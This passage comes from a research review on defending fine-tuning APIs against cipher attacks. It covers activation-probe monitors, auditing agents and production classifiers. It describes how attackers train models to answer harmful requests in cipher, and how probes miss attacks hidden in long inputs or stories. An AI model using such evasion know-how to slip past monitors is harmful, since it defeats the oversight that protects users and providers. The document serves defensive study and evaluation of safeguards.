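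Pernice and Aranguri also keep the prompt fixed. They blend a model with a less safe version of it in varying proportions, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to separate the prompts that would produce one within 100,000 attempts from those that would not. It requires a second model in which the failure is common, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight-line trend might not hold elsewhere.

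They call their approach complementary to the Gumbel-tail method because theirs measures how often the answers to one prompt go wrong, while the power law in the forecasts may mostly reflect the mix of prompts. A developer would therefore need the forecasts to estimate how dangerous the next million prompts will be, and a separate measurement to know the risk from any one prompt precisely.

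## Can misuse hidden in ciphers be detected on a fine-tuning service?

A customer can upload training data that looks harmless and use it to teach a model to answer harmful requests in cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, whose writing Mahfoud co-led, proposes a defense that reads the model's internal activations when each request arrives. The defense did well on the paper's own benchmark, including on ciphers absent from its training. It's less clear whether it detects harm or just ciphers, and the paper doesn't test it against an attacker who knows about it.

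### The provider's two goals

A defense has to catch misuse without blocking legitimate work, so Youstra and colleagues measure both its true positive rate (the share of harmful requests it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it flags).

Besides filtering the training data, the company can change the training process or monitor requests to the finished model. For monitoring, it could use a separate model that the attacker hasn't fine-tuned, but that model may not understand the cipher. The fine-tuned model understands it, but the attacker's training may have made its judgments unreliable.

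The threat seems to grow as models become more capable. Small models reasoned too poorly in cipher for the attack to be useful, but the gap between performance in cipher and in plain text narrowed as model size increased. Youstra and colleagues tried two ciphers that were more secure, but dropped them because the fine-tuned model couldn't write harmful answers in them. They expect future models to learn harder ciphers.

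### The CIFR benchmark

CIFR, the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark, consists of datasets for fine-tuning a model and requests for testing each fine-tuned copy. Six main datasets represent ordinary uses, with two each for general conversation, protein research and distillation. Another 57 small datasets each cover one subject from a standard knowledge test. Seven harmful datasets each teach a different cipher.

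The harmless copies receive both requests for their intended task and harmful requests in plain English, since anyone can try to misuse an ordinary model. The harmful copies receive only harmful requests in their own cipher.

Youstra and colleagues used four of the ciphers to train their monitor and held out three for testing. Two of the test ciphers resemble ciphers from training. The third comes from a new family, though not a very different one, since the paper describes it as a simple substitution cipher, the same broad type as three of the four training ciphers. No combination of cipher and request appeared in both training and testing.

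### How the probe monitor works

A model has to interpret a coded request to answer it. Its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing the text, should therefore contain some trace of the request's meaning, even if a filter can't decipher the text itself.

The probe monitor uses the activations at the last token of the request, because by then the model has processed all of it. In the usual form of a linear probe, the estimated probability of harm is

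r(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b),

where h(x) is the list of activations for request x, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The company chooses what to do at each level. It could reject requests that score above a high threshold, for instance, and send those in a middle range for further checks.

Youstra and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained one probe on layer 32 activations from eight fine-tuned copies, four harmless and four with ciphers. They consider this mixture essential because it let the probe work on new copies and new ciphers. A company could not train a separate probe for each attacker's cipher in advance. Most of the middle layers worked almost as well as layer 32, while the first and last few did worse.

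### Results against three alternatives

They compared the probe with OpenAI's content filter, a separate Claude model, and the fine-tuned copy judging its own input. The instructions for both language-model monitors included warnings about coded messages, with examples. Since the cipher tests contain only harmful requests, each score is a true positive rate:

| Cipher | Probe | Copy judging itself | Separate model | Content filter |
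|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out, scrambled text, familiar family | 96.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Held out, resembles poetry, familiar family | 99.3% | 88.5% | 80.7% | 0.2% |
| Held out, new family | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Used in training, resembles poetry | 100% | 87.4% | 45.8% | 0% |
| Average of all seven ciphers | 99.4% | 96.4% | 89.5% | below 0.1% |

The paper's headline detection accuracy of over 99 percent is an average across seven ciphers, including four that the probe was trained on. On the three held-out ciphers, the probe averaged 98.5 percent, and on one of them it missed about one harmful request in 31.

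Both language-model monitors beat the probe on two of the three held-out ciphers, though by at most half a point on the new family. The probe was more consistent, as the language-model monitors did much worse on the ciphers that resemble poetry, where the separate model caught fewer than half of the harmful requests in one case. These monitors were instructed to treat coded messages as unsafe, which probably helped them most when the text was visibly scrambled.

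On the harmless copies, the probe's accuracy was between 99.6 and 100 percent, so its false positive rate was at most 0.4 percent if all of its errors were false alarms. The language-model monitors were nearly as accurate on most of these tests, but fell to 86 and 83 percent on one set of general conversation. The content filter's accuracy was between 66 and 79 percent on six of the seven tests.

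### Does the probe detect harm, or ciphers?

A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers. Adding one cipher family to the training data greatly improved its performance, and each further family helped a little more. Youstra and colleagues conclude that the model represents harm in a way that doesn't depend on the particular cipher.

They also found that harm can be read from many independent directions in the activations, where a direction is a weighted combination of activations like the one the probe learns. They fitted a probe, removed the information along its direction, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, and later ones beat chance until around the 300th. A defense that relies on one direction could therefore miss harm that shows up along others.

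Both findings could also be explained by the probe having learned to recognize ciphers rather than misuse. CIFR has no harmless requests in cipher, because Youstra and colleagues left the harmless use of a cipher-trained copy undefined. A monitor that flagged every coded message, including a request for a cake recipe, would therefore get a perfect score on the cipher tests. This explanation is an inference from the benchmark's design, and the paper doesn't show that the probe works this way. But it would account for the improvement from adding one cipher family, and the difference between coded and ordinary text is large enough that it could easily appear along many directions.

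In the paper's training procedure, harmful examples come from cipher-trained copies of the model and harmless ones from ordinary copies. A probe could therefore also do well by detecting which kind of copy it is attached to, regardless of what the request means.

The probe was at least 99.9 percent accurate on the protein sequences, even though they look like scrambled text, which rules out the simplest version of this worry. The harmful requests in plain English could also help settle the question, but the paper's main results don't show them separately. A more direct test would be to send harmless coded requests to the cipher-trained copies and count how many the probe flags.

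Probes for harmful text have failed in this way before. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), such probes were over 98 percent accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data, apparently because they had learned surface patterns. A cipher detector would still be useful to a company that bans hidden codes altogether, but it could block legitimate work on a service whose customers have good reasons to use unusual encodings.

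### Attackers who adapt

Youstra and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defense and tries to get around it. This matters more for a fine-tuning service than for an ordinary chatbot, because the attacker helps shape the activations that the probe uses. The tests on held-out ciphers show that the probe can handle some new codes, but nobody designed those codes to defeat it.

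Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that an attack can consist entirely of training examples and requests that look harmless individually, which limits any defense that judges them one at a time. The obvious response is to judge more of them together. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions, according to *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS.

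### Auditing the whole fine-tuning job

The company running a fine-tuning service can also examine the entire dataset and the fine-tuned model before the customer gets access. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this task to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent can read and summarize the training data, question the model as it was before and after training, run code, and test the model on 330 harmful requests. It can adapt those requests to any pattern it finds in the data, such as a cipher. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

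They tested the agent on eight kinds of attack, two of which used ciphers, and on five harmless fine-tunes, auditing each 20 times. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the agent with all its tools detected 56.2 percent of the attacks. It caught each kind at least some of the time. The agent could learn ciphers from the training examples alone, although it had more trouble with the one that resembles poetry.

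With a stricter threshold that produced no false alarms, the same agent caught only 6.2 percent. Egler and colleagues did better with a second agent that reviewed ten separate audits before deciding. Using only the training data and conversations with the models, it caught 49.4 percent with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 percent for a single agent with the same tools.

These false positive rates are rough, because they come from five harmless models. In the single-agent tests, 1 percent means one audit out of 100. Some false alarms were also reasonable. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully.

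Egler and colleagues say that attackers could still often evade the agent. If it had an independent 56.2 percent chance of catching each attempt, an attacker with three accounts would have an 82 percent chance of getting at least one model through. The probe scored higher than the agent, but that doesn't make it better, because its task was easier. It judged requests in a few known types of attack, whereas the agent had to judge whole jobs across a wider range of attacks, including some with no cipher.

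They suggested giving the agent access to activations as well, and work in 2026 supports the idea. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates activations into readable text. Agents that used it to investigate a deliberately misaligned model outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without seeing the training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that examining individual neurons helps an auditor discover hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, but that the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. *CANARY* (2026) proposes comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's to find harmful training before it shows up in the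 fine-tuned model's answers.

### Activation probes in production

In January 2026, two companies reported on how probes for their public models cope with real traffic and determined attackers. Neither report is about fine-tuning services, so users in these cases can't retrain the model that the probe reads.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language-model monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes were fragile when the input changed. A simple linear probe trained on short requests missed 99 percent of attacks placed inside very long inputs. The design they selected missed only 3 percent of these, but it missed 42 percent of attacks that another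 model had disguised as part of a story, compared with 21 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) combined a probe with a separate classifier to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and Perez, the cipher paper's two supervisors, also worked on this system. Its probe reads every layer and smooths its scores over neighboring tokens, and it performed worse with fewer layers. The cipher paper's probe reads one layer at one token, so it may have room to improve. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the combined system, human testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

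Probes may become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason for Anthropic to improve methods that inspect activations, since monitors that read only text could miss more.

### False alarms, blocking and review

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that its monitor catches 99 percent of the harmful ones and flags 0.4 percent of the rest:

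| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 | about 40,000 |

About one alarm in 41 is real. As in the forecasting paper, a small rate produces a large number of cases at the scale of public use. The proportion of real alarms also falls sharply when misuse is rarer. With 100 harmful requests instead of 1,000, about one alarm in 400 would be real.

If the company blocks every flagged request, it refuses 40,000 legitimate requests to stop 990 harmful ones. That may be worth it when a single harmful answer could be catastrophic. Anthropic chose this kind of trade-off in its cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which block many harmless requests to provide what it calls a "safety margin". But a customer who paid to train a model for unusual data could find it unusable if the false alarms fall mostly on that kind of data.

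Sending flagged requests to a second check disrupts legitimate users much less. Suppose this check clears 99 percent of the false alarms and confirms 95 percent of the real ones. About 400 harmless requests and 940 harmful ones would remain flagged, so most of the alarms would be real. However, 50 more harmful requests would get through. The second check must also be able to decode the cipher, which a separate model may be unable to do.

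Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on real traffic. Over a month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, their probe sent about 5.5 percent to the second classifier, and the full system flagged only 0.05 percent for refusal. Blocking everything the probe flagged would have caused about 110 times as many refusals. The second stage helped partly because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

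A fine-tuning service could also count alarms by customer. At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a legitimate customer who sends 1,000 requests would trigger about four alarms, while an attacker who uses a cipher for most of the same number of requests would trigger hundreds. The service could then audit the training data and model of any customer with an unusually high count. This would work less well if an attacker sent only a few coded requests among many ordinary ones, or if a legitimate customer's data regularly triggered false alarms from the probe.
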